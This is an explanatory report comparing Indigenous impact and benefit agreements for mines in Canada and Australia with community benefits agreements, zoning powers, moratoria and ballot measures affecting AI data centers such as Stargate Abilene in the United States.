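# Local consent for AI data centers: lessons from mining impact and benefit agreements

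## Mining agreements, community benefits agreements and AI data centers

An impact and benefit agreement (IBA) is a contract in which a developer, most often a mining company, gives an Indigenous community benefits and safeguards, usually in return for the community's support of a project. Mining companies in Canada have signed IBAs since the 1990s. Australian companies sign related agreements with the holders of native title, the rights in land that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples hold under their own laws and customs and that Australian courts recognize. In the United States, developers sign similar contracts, called community benefits agreements (CBAs), with local governments or residents' coalitions to set out what the host community receives.

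The host community here means the people who live beside a project or hold rights in its land, whether or not they have a government of their own. For much of the past thirty years, the project was a mine, a stadium or a wind farm. Now it may be AI compute infrastructure, which includes the data centers, chips, power supply and cooling that companies use to train and run AI models. Some towns negotiate with developers over money, water and noise, while others refuse the projects. Mining agreements are an obvious source of guidance, although data centers resemble mines only in part.

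### A data center campus in Abilene, Texas

A data center holds racks of computer servers. The most important servers for AI contain graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that handle the heavy mathematics of AI models. The building also needs fiber-optic cables to move data, backup power to prevent crashes during outages, and constant cooling because the servers give off intense heat (Rockefeller Institute of Government, 2026). Before the AI boom, a data center might have been a single city building of 100,000 to 300,000 square feet, according to Fortune (2026). The new campuses can cover millions of square feet on hundreds or thousands of acres.

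Stargate Abilene, in west Texas, is one of the largest AI data centers. Only two known sites draw more power for computing, according to the research group Epoch AI. Crusoe developed the site, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Land clearing began in May 2024. In *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Epoch AI estimates that all eight buildings were running by November 1, 2026, with 824 megawatts (MW) of power for computing equipment and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Oracle had confirmed six of the buildings in September, and Epoch AI inferred the other two from the pace of construction. With cooling and other systems included, total power is typically about 1.3 times the computing figure, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so Abilene's total would be about 1,070 MW.

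The nonprofit newsroom Floodlight reported in July 2026 that the campus covers 1,100 acres and has its own 360 MW gas plant with 10 turbines, and 62 backup diesel generators. Crusoe told Floodlight that the turbines would serve only as backup. But their permits allow continuous use, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes the current supply as a mix of on-site gas and grid power. The developers have applied to add 41 turbines and 18 generators.

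Water is a smaller burden at Abilene than the site's size suggests. Many data centers cool by evaporating water, which the operator must keep replacing. Abilene uses a closed loop, which circulates the same water through sealed pipes to outdoor chillers that release its heat into the air. Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* puts the initial fill at one million gallons per building. Elsewhere, Crusoe estimates that a 200 MW facility of this design uses about 910,000 gallons a year in total, compared with up to five million gallons a day for a large data center with evaporative cooling. These are the developer's own numbers, but the two designs differ so much that a town needs to know which one a developer proposes before it can bargain over water.

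Construction employs far more people than operation does. Oracle representatives said the Abilene project created 9,000 construction jobs and would bring 1,000 long-term ones (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*, 2026). The Development Corporation of Abilene, the city's economic development body, had expected only 400 direct jobs (*Project Radiance*, 2025). Even on Oracle's figure, each permanent job corresponds to about $31 million of capital. Meta expects a similar drop in Richland Parish, Louisiana, from more than 7,500 workers at the peak of construction to 1,000 afterwards (ConstructConnect, *Project Spotlight*, 2026).

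The construction workers also need somewhere to live. Hunt and colleagues found that average rent in Abilene rose by nearly 50% in a year, to almost $2,600 a month. Many residents blame the project, although the city was short of housing before it began.

### The Raglan Agreement

The best-known early IBA concerns a nickel mine in Nunavik, the Inuit region of northern Quebec. The mining company Falconbridge wanted to truck concentrate from its Raglan site to the coast at Deception Bay and ship it south. According to CIM Magazine's *North Star*, an Inuit mayor named Arngak paid an unexpected visit to the company's chief executive and pressed for an agreement before mining began. After years of sometimes contentious negotiation, the parties signed on February 28, 1995. Nunatsiaq News' *The Raglan Agreement at 20* calls it the first IBA between a mining company and an Indigenous group in Canada.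 Makivvik, the corporation that represents the Inuit of Nunavik and signed the agreement, says only that it was among the earliest.

The other Inuit signatories were the village and landholding corporations of Salluit and Kangiqsujuaq, the two nearest communities. They negotiated as holders of rights and claims as well as neighbors. A draft of *The Raglan Agreement* (1995), dated a month before the signing, cites Inuit rights on the mainland under an existing land claims agreement. It also cites Inuit claims to the offshore waters, which Inuit were then negotiating with the Canadian government. The mine's shipping route ran through those waters.

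Under the draft, the company would pay $1 million when the mine went ahead and another $1 million when production began. Fixed annual payments would then start at $575,000 and rise in steps to $1,075,000. The company would also pay 4.5% of the mine's operating cash flow, but only after deducting its initial investment, capital spending and running costs. Losses carried forward, so a new mine could operate for some time before the company owed any of this share. In good years, the share was much larger than the fixed payments. The mine paid Makivvik $9.3 million in 2006 and $16.7 million in 2007, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Raglan Mine*, and the fixed payments in the draft could account for little more than $1 million of either sum.

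Money takes up only one of the draft's fourteen sections. Others deal with:

- environmental harm, with a list of expected impacts, measures to reduce them, and monitoring
- training and hiring priority for Inuit workers
- contracts for Inuit-owned businesses
- a committee of three Inuit and three company representatives to oversee the agreement
- the settlement of disputes, by arbitration in some cases
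- restoration of the land after the mine closes

The draft also has an assignment clause, which determines whether a new owner takes over the old owner's promises. The company could transfer the agreement to an affiliate that accepted all its terms, but needed Inuit consent to transfer it to anyone else.

In exchange, the Inuit parties promised not to sue or take any other action to prevent or delay the mine's authorization. The promise held only as long as the company met its own obligations, and it covered only the project as described. It would not cover mining in certain outlying areas, or processing more than one million tonnes of ore a year, until both sides had signed a new annex on the expansion's impacts. If they could not agree, the matter would go to binding arbitration. The Inuit therefore kept some bargaining power after signing the agreement. Omaira Garcia, whose house stands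 about 500 yards from the Abilene gas plant, had nothing comparable and learned of the plan for 41 more turbines from a Floodlight reporter.

Such agreements are now routine in Canada. The Mining Association of Canada's *Mining-Indigenous Relationship Agreements* counts more than 500 in place. They are legally binding and typically confidential, which the association attributes to the wishes of the Indigenous party. They commonly cover training, employment, business development, environmental care and community investment, similar to the terms of the Raglan agreement.

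### Agreements in Australia and the United States

Australia's version grew out of legislation. Parliament passed the Native Title Act in 1993, a year after the High Court first recognized native title, and amended it in 1998 to create the Indigenous land use agreement (ILUA). An ILUA covers the use of native title land and, once registered, binds all native title holders in the area, including people who never signed it. This is valuable to a mining company because a later claimant cannot reopen the deal. A typical ILUA records the native title holders' consent to a project and sets terms for compensation, access to land, the protection of cultural sites, and jobs.

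*Powering Progress*, a guide from the World Resources Institute (WRI), traces American community benefits agreements (CBAs) to urban commercial real estate and distinguishes two kinds. In a private CBA, the developer signs with a coalition of residents, unions or community groups. In a public CBA, it signs with a local government, which can make rezoning or a utility connection conditional on the deal. Private CBAs remain rare for data centers. WRI believes the first public CBA for data centers was signed in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, where three developers agreed to provide $20 million for local programs, use only clean energy, limit noise, and draw no more than 20,000 gallons of city water a day at each campus.

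Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026) describes other CBAs that cover construction and permanent jobs, worker training, road and grid improvements, electricity rates and public reporting. Community benefits may also appear under another heading in a development agreement, a contract between a developer and a local government on land use, infrastructure and taxes. Many deals include a tax abatement, which reduces or waives taxes the project would otherwise owe. Abilene's city council granted Stargate an 85% abatement. A developer may then make a payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT), an agreed sum that replaces part of the lost tax revenue. A town that counts a PILOT as a benefit should therefore subtract the tax it gave up.

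### Consultation, consent and veto

People on both sides of these disputes use "consultation" and "consent" loosely, and the difference decides how much a community can ask for.

Consultation means a decision-maker must hear the community and take its views seriously. A ministry that listens to an Indigenous nation's objections and moves a haul road to protect a river has consulted, even if it then approves the mine while the nation still opposes it. Canada's government has a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples, and where appropriate accommodate them, before making decisions that may affect their rights.

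Consent means that the community itself agrees, as the Inuit parties did when they signed the Raglan agreement. Under the international standard of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), Indigenous peoples should agree to a project on their land before it begins, without pressure and with full information. The standard does not necessarily give them the legal power to stop a project, and a government may approve one after a community has withheld its consent.

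A veto is the power to stop a project, and a veto point is a step in the approval process at which one body has that power. A town council has a veto if a data center needs rezoning, the council may lawfully refuse to rezone, and no higher authority can overrule it. A moratorium is a temporary legal halt on accepting or approving applications. It is weaker than a veto because it expires, but it can still delay a developer.

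Some arrangements fall in between, such as Australia's right to negotiate, which gives native title parties a period of bargaining over a mine, followed by arbitration, but no veto. The group that bears the burden may also not be the one that holds a veto. In Abilene, the city council voted on the tax abatement, but several of the closest neighbors say nobody told them about the project until construction was under way. Floodlight reported that the state permits for the first turbines and generators required no public notice or comment.

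### How far the comparison holds

| | Raglan mine | Abilene data center |
|---|---|---|
| Local burdens | Mine waste, trucks, shipping through a hunting area | Dust, traffic, turbine exhaust, higher rents |
| Profits | Mostly to owners outside the region | Mostly to companies and investors elsewhere |
| Permanent jobs | One of Nunavik's largest employers | 400 to 1,000 expected |
| Capital | Mine, road, port and smelter works | About $31 billion |
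| Choice of site | Fixed by the ore | Open to the developer |
| Host community's position | Treaty rights and land claims | Local land-use and tax powers |
| Working life | More than 30 years | Chips age within years |

The first four rows explain why the analogy appeals to people. In both industries, a distant company spends heavily in one place and residents put up with the disturbance. The analogy is weakest on jobs. Raglan's Inuit employees earn a combined $18 million a year, according to *The Raglan Agreement 30 years of collaboration and innovation*, published by Glencore, the mine's current owner. Hiring and training clauses can therefore provide much of a mining agreement's value. They can provide less at a data center, where most of the jobs end with construction.

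The remaining rows show deeper differences. A mining company that fails to reach agreement with the people on the land above the ore must wait, pay more, go ahead against their opposition or give up the deposit, whereas a data center developer can try another county. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had planned to expand at Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, then moved the planned expansion to other locations. But Microsoft promptly took up the adjacent 900 MW site, which suggests that land with power nearby is scarce. How easily projects move also matters for compute governance, meaning public control over AI through reporting, inspection, export rules or limits applied to the chips and data centers it needs. If refused projects are built in another state, local refusals change where AI computing happens but do little to limit its total amount.

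Indigenous parties also hold rights that towns lack. The Inuit negotiated as holders of treaty rights, and a court or government had to take their claims into account. An American town's powers are granted by its state, which can withdraw them. Texas, for instance, bars its local governments from requiring CBAs, according to WRI. But a town may control zoning or a water connection, while some Indigenous communities have no equally direct way to stop a project on land they claim.

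The last difference is the owner's time horizon. Raglan's expected life of more than thirty years gives the company a reason to keep good relations with its neighbors and allows time for a profit share to pay out. AI chips become outdated much sooner, and the owner must then decide whether to refit the building, sell it or leave. Tax deals can last far longer than the chips. Brookings cites an 80% property tax abatement over 35 years for a Meta data center in El Paso and warns that a town could still be giving tax exemptions to a data center that has closed.

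## The legal power to refuse a mine in Canada and Australia

How much an Indigenous community can ask of a mining company depends heavily on what happens if the community refuses a mine. On Aboriginal land in Australia's Northern Territory, a refusal normally bars mining companies for five years. On native title land, a refusal leads to arbitration, which can approve the mine but cannot award the community a royalty. Canadian law falls between the two and varies by region.

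| Where | Who can refuse | What follows a refusal | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal land, Northern Territory | Land council, for the traditional owners, before exploration | No new application for five years | Federal government, in the national interest |
| Nunavut | No one outright, but a major project needs an Inuit agreement to start | Arbitration of the terms | Arbitrator |
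| Canada, duty to consult | No one, unless the community has proven title | Government may approve after consulting | Government, subject to the courts |
| Native title land, Australia | Only the tribunal | Arbitration after six months, with no royalty | Tribunal, then a federal minister |

### Land council consent in the Northern Territory

After a judge ruled in 1971 that Australian law did not recognize communal native title, the federal government set up a commission to find another way to recognize Aboriginal land rights in the Northern Territory. Its commissioner, Justice Woodward, concluded that to withhold from Aboriginal people a right to prevent mining would be "to deny the reality of their land rights" (quoted in the Northern Land Council's *Mining Exploration and Production*). Parliament passed the Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act in 1976. Land trusts now hold about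 half of the Territory for its traditional owners, according to *Indigenous Land Rights in Australia* (Mascher, 2022). They hold the land as freehold, but the Crown still owns the minerals.

Traditional owners exercise their veto through a land council, a public body that represents Aboriginal people in a region. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act 1976* (2024) sets out the procedure, which starts before anyone drills. A company first needs the Territory mining minister's permission to negotiate. It then sends the land council an exploration proposal, and the council calls meetings of the traditional owners. The company's representatives may explain the project at the first meetings, but the owners can exclude them from later ones.

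The council may consent only if the owners, as a group, understand and agree to the terms. It must also judge the terms reasonable. Other Aboriginal communities that the project may affect have a right to give their views but no veto.

The standard negotiating period lasts 22 months, starting in the January after the application arrives, and the two sides can extend it. If the council has not decided by the end of the period, the minister's permission lapses and the application fails. Delay therefore hurts the company more than the owners. The company can submit substantially the same proposal again, but the second negotiation can last at most 12 months.

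A formal refusal has a longer effect. Under section 48 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023), nobody may apply to explore the same land for five years. For the next 30 days, only the refused company may apply. If it does not, the land opens to others. The land council can ask the federal minister to lift the bar early, but the minister must be satisfied that the council did not refuse in order to get more money, that its original concern no longer applies, and that the public interest requires a new application. The bar covers only one class of resource, so a council that has refused gas exploration may still receive an application to look for gold on the same land.

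Australia's federal government can override a land council's refusal. The *Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Amendment (No. 3)* (1987) requires the consent of both the federal minister and the land council for an exploration licence, unless the Governor-General, the Crown's representative, proclaims that the national interest requires the licence. Even then, the company must try to agree on terms with the council, which can take 180 days or longer, and an arbitrator sets the terms if they fail. According to Mascher, no government had used this power by December 2022.

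The veto's serious weakness, however, is that it applies only to exploration. The owners get no second vote when the company finds ore and wants to dig a mine. The council and the company then have 12 months to agree on terms. If they cannot, a mining commissioner sets the terms they should have reached in a good-faith commercial negotiation. If the company is willing to sign, the council must sign too. If the council refuses, the minister signs in its name.

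This arrangement protects a company from spending years on exploration only to lose its discovery. But it forces the owners to decide when they know least about the mine. Their one safeguard is that the minister can stop the mine if it departs from the description in the company's exploration application and would harm the land and its people so much that the council would not have agreed. The minister must also find that the national interest does not require the mine. The Inuit at Raglan negotiated better protection in their contract, which required a new annex on the impacts of certain expansions.

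Mining companies still explore and mine in the Northern Territory despite the veto. In 2022, about a third of Aboriginal land there was under an exploration licence or an application still in negotiation, according to the Central Land Council's *Making mining agreements*. Because that figure includes pending applications, it measures companies' interest in the land better than landowners' consent. Newmont's Tanami mine, in the same council's region, produces about 500,000 ounces of gold a year.

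### Compulsory agreements in Nunavut

In Nunavut, in Canada's Arctic, a company cannot start a major project without an agreement with Inuit, but Inuit cannot block the project simply by declining to sign.

The rule comes from Article 26 of the Nunavut Agreement, the land claims treaty that Inuit and the Canadian government signed in 1993. For mining, it covers projects that develop resources under Inuit-owned land and either involve more than 200 person-years of employment in the territory over any five years or have capital costs above $35 million at 1986 prices. It does not cover exploration. The company and the Inuit organization for the area must start negotiating at least 180 days before the project's planned start, unless they agree otherwise.

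If talks fail, an arbitrator can decide the terms, guided by principles in Article 26. Benefits should reflect the size and nature of the project and help bring Inuit living standards up to those of other Canadians. They should not burden the developer so heavily that the project stops being viable, so an arbitrator who follows these principles will not set terms designed to stop a mine.

Inuit have a stronger power on roughly a tenth of their land, where they own the minerals as well as the surface and can decline to lease them. Elsewhere, a refusal is more likely to come from the environmental review. Inuit organizations nominate some members of the Nunavut Impact Review Board, which in 2022 recommended against expanding the Mary River iron mine on Baffin Island. The federal minister accepted the recommendation, although the mine already had an agreement with Inuit.

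The Nunavut rule is unusual because most Canadian governments leave the form and content of IBAs to the parties. Stack, a lawyer writing in the *Osgoode Hall Law Journal*, treats the Inuit agreements as an exception and notes that ordinary contract law still applies to them. Cassels, a Canadian law firm, points to a similar rule in the Labrador Inuit agreement of 2005, which restricts development until an impact and benefits agreement is in place. Under the Tlicho agreement of 2003, in the Northwest Territories, the government must make the developer of a major mining project negotiate with the Tlicho government, but the two sides need not reach a deal.

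Cassels prefers the Tlicho approach. In its view, uncertainty pushes both sides to compromise: the company fears delay or rejection, while the community fears that the government will approve the mine anyway. If the law guarantees an agreement, both have less reason to compromise. Cassels concedes that when the parties bargain over regulatory risk, two communities suffering the same harm can receive different benefits because different rules apply to them. The argument for leaving the parties alone also depends on both of them fearing failure, and under Australia's right to negotiate, the company often has little to fear.

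### The duty to consult

Most Indigenous communities in Canada have neither a veto like the land councils' nor a provision like Article 26. They rely on the duty to consult, which the Supreme Court of Canada set out in *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* in 2004. The province had transferred a logging licence on the islands of Haida Gwaii to the forestry company Weyerhaeuser over Haida objections. The Haida claimed title to the islands but had not yet proved it in court, and the old cedars might be logged before they did.

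The Court held that a government must consult as soon as it knows, or should know, of a possible Aboriginal right that its decision could harm. The depth of consultation depends on how strong the claim appears and how serious the harm would be. Little more than notice and a discussion may be required if the claim is weak and the intrusion minor, but the government may have to change its plans if the claim is strong and the potential harm is serious.

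But the Court said the process gives no veto while a claim remains unproven. It placed the duty on the government alone. A government may ask a company to carry out some of the consultation, but the government remains responsible for the result.

Ten years later, in *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia*, the Court declared that the Tsilhqot'in held Aboriginal title to about 1,750 square kilometers of central British Columbia, the first such declaration in Canadian history. A proven claim gives a First Nation much more power than an unproven one. Title holders decide how their land is used, and anyone else who wants to use it must seek their consent.

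Even this is not an absolute veto. The government can override the title holders' refusal if it proves that it consulted properly, that it has a compelling and substantial public purpose, and that the public benefit outweighs the harm to the title holders. The Court accepted that mining could be such a purpose, but added that no project may deprive future generations of the benefit of the land.

Few communities can obtain even this qualified power. The Tsilhqot'in trial took 339 days over five years, and the appeals took several more years. A mining company planning to build in the next few years will usually face a claim that no court has settled.

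The company nonetheless has good reasons to sign an agreement. Cassels lists permit delays, rejections and expensive conditions among the risks that Indigenous opposition creates. *Tsilhqot'in* added the risk that a government may have to cancel a project it approved without consent if the community later proves title. The Court pointed out that governments and companies could avoid this risk by obtaining consent at the start, whether or not the community had proved title. An unproven claim can therefore strengthen a community's position in negotiations, even though it gives no right to stop a mine.

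Indigenous communities are also under pressure to sign, because the government may approve the mine whether or not they do, and an agreement may be their only way to get something in return. Stack writes that such pressures lead many groups to consent by contract to projects that many of their members oppose. The number of IBAs in Canada is therefore weak evidence of how many communities would have accepted a mine if they had been free to refuse it.

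### Free, prior and informed consent in Canadian law

British Columbia's Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act, passed in 2019, and a similar federal act, passed in 2021, seemed likely to move Canada from consultation toward consent. Each commits the government to bring its laws into line with the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Article 32(2) of that declaration calls on states to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith "in order to obtain" their free and informed consent before approving projects such as mines.

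Lawyers disagree about whether this wording obliges a state to get consent or only to make a genuine attempt to get it. Canada's Federal Court came closer to the second reading in 2025, in a case that Kebaowek First Nation brought over a nuclear waste site near the Ottawa River. It held that the UN declaration calls for a more demanding form of consultation, aimed at mutual agreement, but gives no veto. First Peoples Law (2026) reported in November that Kebaowek was turning to the Supreme Court.

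The largest test so far concerns the registration of mineral claims, the first step in mining. In British Columbia, prospectors known as "free miners" could register a claim on Crown land through an automated website, without anyone consulting the First Nation concerned. According to JFK Law, Gitxaała Nation and Ehattesaht First Nation argued that this breached the duty to consult, the provincial act and the UN declaration. The trial judge agreed about the duty to consult but would not enforce the provincial act.

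On December 5, 2025, the province's Court of Appeal went further, declaring by two judges to one that the claims system was inconsistent with article 32(2), according to Fasken's *UNDRIP in Action* (2025). The ruling meant that courts could now test provincial laws against the UN declaration, but it did not let First Nations veto mines. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault, in *B.C. Court of Appeal finds mineral tenure regime inconsistent with UNDRIP*, warned that the ruling could open other laws and project approvals to challenge.

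Premier David Eby, whose party had passed the act, planned to suspend it but backed down in April 2026 after many First Nations leaders objected (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Elections BC allows petition bid for Indigenous law's repeal to proceed*). By October, both main parties were criticizing the act in the provincial election campaign (Waters, 2026, *B.C.'s Indigenous Rights law is now an election issue*). The Conservatives won and plan to repeal it.

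The province's appeal, *Chief Gold Commissioner of British Columbia, et al. v. Sm'ooygit Nees Hiwaas*, was already before the Supreme Court of Canada. The Court's docket shows a hearing set for January 19 and 20, 2027, with 33 interveners or groups of interveners. In early December 2026, the new attorney general, Caroline Elliott, asked the Court to delay the hearing until after the government's first legislative session. She argues that repeal would make the issues in the case moot (Powless, 2026, *B.C. asks High Court to delay hearing DRIPA case until after spring*).

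British Columbia would still have to consult First Nations after a repeal, because the duty to consult rests on section 35 of Canada's constitution and no provincial legislature can remove it. The same section protects treaties such as the Nunavut Agreement. But repeal would remove the province's commitment to the UN declaration and the section of the act that allows the government to share decisions with First Nations or make those decisions subject to their consent. The province used that section in 2022 to sign a consent agreement with the Tahltan over the Eskay Creek gold mine.

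Mascher notes that Australia has no equivalent of section 35. The Northern Territory veto is the strongest of the powers described here, but the federal Parliament could abolish it with an ordinary law.

### Australia's right to negotiate

The Native Title Act of 1993 gives native title parties a right to negotiate over a proposed mine. These parties include groups with a registered claim as well as those whose title a court has recognized. Once the government gives notice that it intends to grant a mining lease, the government, the company and the native title party must negotiate in good faith. After six months, any of them can take the matter to arbitration, usually before the National Native Title Tribunal.

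The Tribunal can forbid the mine, allow it, or allow it with conditions. A federal minister can overrule the Tribunal in the national interest or the interest of the state. For some exploration licences, governments can use an expedited procedure that skips the negotiation, unless the native title party objects and wins.

A negotiated agreement can give the community a share of the mine's profits, income or output. If the talks end without an agreement and the Tribunal arbitrates, section 38(2) of the act bars it from imposing any condition that ties payments to what the mine earns or produces.

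In the fifth month of talks, the community has reason to accept a poor offer, and the company has little reason to improve it. If they fail to agree, the community loses any chance of a royalty, while the company can expect approval without paying one. The community may get compensation in another form, but only if it can document how its members use the land and what the mine would take from them. That research takes time and money, and it is harder for groups that governments forced off the land long ago.

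The political scientist Ciaran O'Faircheallaigh found in *Native Title and Agreement Making in the Mining Industry* (2004) that supporters of the system were mostly wrong to expect mutual pressure, with companies fearing both delay and the Tribunal's decision. Many companies were in no hurry. Some were securing ore for an existing mine years before they needed it, and others were waiting for slower permits anyway. The Tribunal had never refused any project. It often attached few conditions, and in a 1999 case involving WMC Resources it declined to add any to protect cultural heritage because it considered state law sufficient. Yet state heritage laws had failed to protect sites in every major mining state.

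The Tribunal has since refused at least three projects, all in Western Australia. The first, in 2009, was a potash mine at Lake Disappointment, a place of great spiritual importance to the Martu people. The company returned to negotiations and signed an agreement with the Martu two years later. In 2011 the Tribunal refused mining leases in the Weld Range and near Wiluna, again because of the importance of sites on the land. A company can therefore lose at arbitration, but the risk is small for most companies, given three refusals in more than thirty years, particularly where the land has no such site.

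Strong opposition does not necessarily change the outcome. In 2022 the Gomeroi people of northern New South Wales voted 162 to 2 against an agreement with the energy company Santos, which wanted to drill for gas near Narrabri. The Tribunal allowed the project later that year. The Gomeroi appealed, and in 2024 the court ruled that the Tribunal should have considered climate change and sent the case back for another decision. The Tribunal allowed the project again in May 2025.

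Companies and native title parties can avoid this procedure by negotiating an ILUA, and Mascher reports that they now commonly do. Mascher calls these agreements a "pathway to consent", since native title holders can set the terms on which a project goes ahead. But the arbitration still affects the negotiation, because both sides know that a group that rejects a company's ILUA may end up before the Tribunal.

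In 2024 the federal government asked the Australian Law Reform Commission to review the future acts regime, the part of the Native Title Act that covers mining and other new uses of native title land. The Commission's discussion paper of May 2025 proposed repealing section 38(2)'s ban on profit- and production-based payments in arbitration. A company could then no longer avoid a royalty simply by letting the talks fail, though the community would still have no veto.

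### Does stronger law produce better agreements?

If legal power matters, communities with more of it should get better agreements. O'Faircheallaigh tested this in a 2004 paper, using information on agreements signed between 1978 and 2003 for 66 mining projects and 7 pipelines. The paper compared what the agreements offered in money, jobs, environmental protection and cultural heritage.

Agreements made under the right to negotiate were generally weaker than those made under the Northern Territory's land rights law. Agreements with low payments also tended to offer vague promises on jobs and little say over the environment, so native title groups were not simply accepting less money in return for other benefits. The groups did not seem to be getting better with practice, since the payments agreed in 2000 to 2003 were no larger than those of the late 1990s.

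The comparison is limited because many agreements are confidential, and O'Faircheallaigh could not say what share of the national total the sample represented. Projects in different regions also differ in ways other than the law that governs them. Still, the results fit the companies' incentives, since a company tends to offer less where it can get its mine without signing an agreement or paying a royalty.

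Two findings do not fit this pattern as well. Agreements under the right to negotiate varied enormously, although the same statute governed all of them. Some of the stronger agreements also came from negotiations that no law required, where a company had chosen to deal with the local Aboriginal people. O'Faircheallaigh noted that this may be because communities in voluntary talks did not face the six-month deadline and the arbitration that could follow it. A weak legal right may leave a community worse off than having no formal procedure.

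By 2021 O'Faircheallaigh was putting less emphasis on law. *Explaining outcomes from negotiated agreements in Australia and Canada* (2021) argues that Indigenous political mobilization, rather than differences in legal regimes or flaws in IBAs themselves, is vital to explaining why some agreements are much better than others. A community that is organized, agrees on its aims and can put public pressure on a company may win better terms under a weak law than a divided community without advisers wins under a stronger one.

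This account is persuasive about why results vary under a single statute, which the statute itself cannot explain. It is a weaker reason to discount the law, because law helps create the organizations that mobilize. The Northern Territory's land councils exist because of the 1976 act, which also provides their funding. Makivvik, which negotiated the Raglan agreement, grew out of a 1975 land claims settlement. When such an organization wins a strong agreement, it is hard to separate the effect of its political skill from that of the legal rights that gave it a place in the negotiations.

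The two explanations lead to different advice. If the law matters most, reformers should concentrate on vetoes and on rules such as section 38(2). Legal change can take decades, and a new government can reverse it, as British Columbia may soon do. A community that a mining company has already approached cannot wait that long, but it can still settle its own disagreements, hire independent advisers and look for allies before the talks begin.

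## The legal power to refuse a data center in the United States

An American town can often stop a data center by refusing to rezone the land, which is more than most Indigenous communities in Canada or Australia can do about a mine. But the town has this power only while the developer still needs its approval, so it may have nothing to refuse if local zoning already allows data centers. State agencies and utilities control other approvals, and a court may overturn the town's decision.

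### The approvals a data center needs

A zoning ordinance divides a town or county into districts and lists the uses each district allows. Many places wrote theirs before anyone proposed a large data center, so officials may have to treat one as a warehouse or an office. If the district allows that use "by right", planning staff check the developer's plans against fixed rules, such as height limits and minimum distances from the property line. Staff must approve plans that comply, even if neighbors object.

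The town has more control if its ordinance requires a special use permit. The planning commission or council then holds a public hearing on each application and can refuse it or attach conditions. A refusal must be based on the standards in the ordinance, such as noise or traffic, and the developer can challenge it in court. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments, lists Atlanta and Virginia's Fairfax and Loudoun counties among the places that have replaced by-right approval with these permits. Loudoun already has more than 25 million square feet of data centers operating.

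Developers often want to build on farmland, which must first be rezoned. The council decides, usually after advice from a planning commission, and in most states it has wide discretion because a rezoning is a legislative act. If the council refuses, the old zoning stays in place, and the developer must find other land, change the proposal or sue. The power to refuse a rezoning is the nearest American equivalent to the Northern Territory's veto, although a refusal does not automatically trigger a five-year bar.

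Some rural land has no zoning, so residents there cannot stop a data center by opposing a special permit or a rezoning. Texas counties generally lack the power to zone. In Adams County, Ohio, voters approved two measures in November 2026 that brought zoning to unincorporated areas, so a data center there will need suitably zoned land.

State agencies usually issue the air and water permits. They check whether the project meets pollution standards, and local opposition is not in itself a reason to refuse. Pennsylvania's Department of Environmental Protection tells residents that it "does not select project locations". An agency can still stop a project by refusing a required permit or attaching strict conditions to it. Sam Robinson, a deputy chief of staff to Pennsylvania's governor, has said that some sites carry such serious environmental risks that regulation makes building there too expensive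 (Meyer, 2026, *What Shapiro’s new data center order does*).

Electricity is mostly outside a town's control. In much of the country, a utility must serve customers in its territory who meet its terms, and a state commission regulates what it charges. A town has a direct say only if it owns the utility, and even then it may have a duty to serve customers within its boundaries. The developer may also build its own power plant, as at Abilene. Towns more often own the water system than the electric utility. Refusing a water connection is a serious threat to a data center with evaporative cooling, but less so to one with closed-loop cooling.

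Local officials also decide whether to grant property tax abatements. Refusing one does not prohibit a data center, since the developer can still build and pay the full tax, but it may make another site more attractive. In April 2026, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a measure that requires a public vote before the city offers a tax incentive to a data center developer, the Federation of American Scientists reports.

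A town cannot withhold state tax breaks, so a developer that loses a local abatement may still receive a large public subsidy. The state tax breaks may be worth more to the developer than the local one. Pennsylvania exempts qualifying data centers from its 6% sales tax on purchases for building and maintaining their campuses. Meyer reports that this exemption is projected to cost the state more than $2 billion by mid-2031. LeRoy (2026) reports in *‘Community Benefits’ from a Hyperscale Data Center are a Mighty Tall Order* that Georgia is losing $2.5 billion in 2026 alone.

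### Moratoria, bans and ballot measures in 2026

Local governments tightened these controls quickly in 2026. The Federation of American Scientists reviewed 42 local measures from 24 states, of which 33 were from 2026, six from 2025, two from 2024 and one from 2022. The 2026 count includes a vote in Boulder City, Nevada, that had not yet taken place. The federation did not try to collect every measure, so its figures show a steep rise but not the total number of towns that have acted.

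Of the 42 measures, 23 were zoning ordinances and 14 were moratoria. Officials gave almost the same reason for every moratorium. They said their code did not deal with data centers and they needed time to study the effects and write rules before more applications arrived. Denver's council voted unanimously for its pause. Minneapolis adopted a six-month pause that exempts downtown, and Seattle's runs through June 2027. Wright County imposed an emergency moratorium in all 18 of its townships.

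A moratorium is most useful to a town whose code allows data centers by right, because the council can change the code before the next developer applies. If the council doesn't change the code during the moratorium, developers can apply under the old rules when it ends.

Some voters went further than their councils. On June 2, 2026, 86% of those voting in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centers. The Federation of American Scientists calls it the first such ban that American voters enacted.

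On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, a temporary moratorium on data center permits. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) describes it as the first statewide restriction of its kind. The legislature had passed a bill on June 4 that would impose a one-year moratorium on state permits for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more and require a study of their environmental effects. The bill had not yet reached the governor in early December, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026). The bill's supporters want stricter rules than the order provides.

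A statewide moratorium applies to every town, whether or not it wants a data center. It therefore protects towns with little or no zoning power, but it is a poor example of local consent because the state decides for everyone.

The largest set of public votes came on November 3. Voters sided with limiting data centers on 40 of 41 local measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the election reference site Ballotpedia.

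| Result on November 3, 2026 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning for unincorporated areas | 2 |
| Required a public vote on certain projects | 2 |
| Required financial guarantees from developers seeking certain tax breaks | 1 |
| Rejected a rezoning | 4 |
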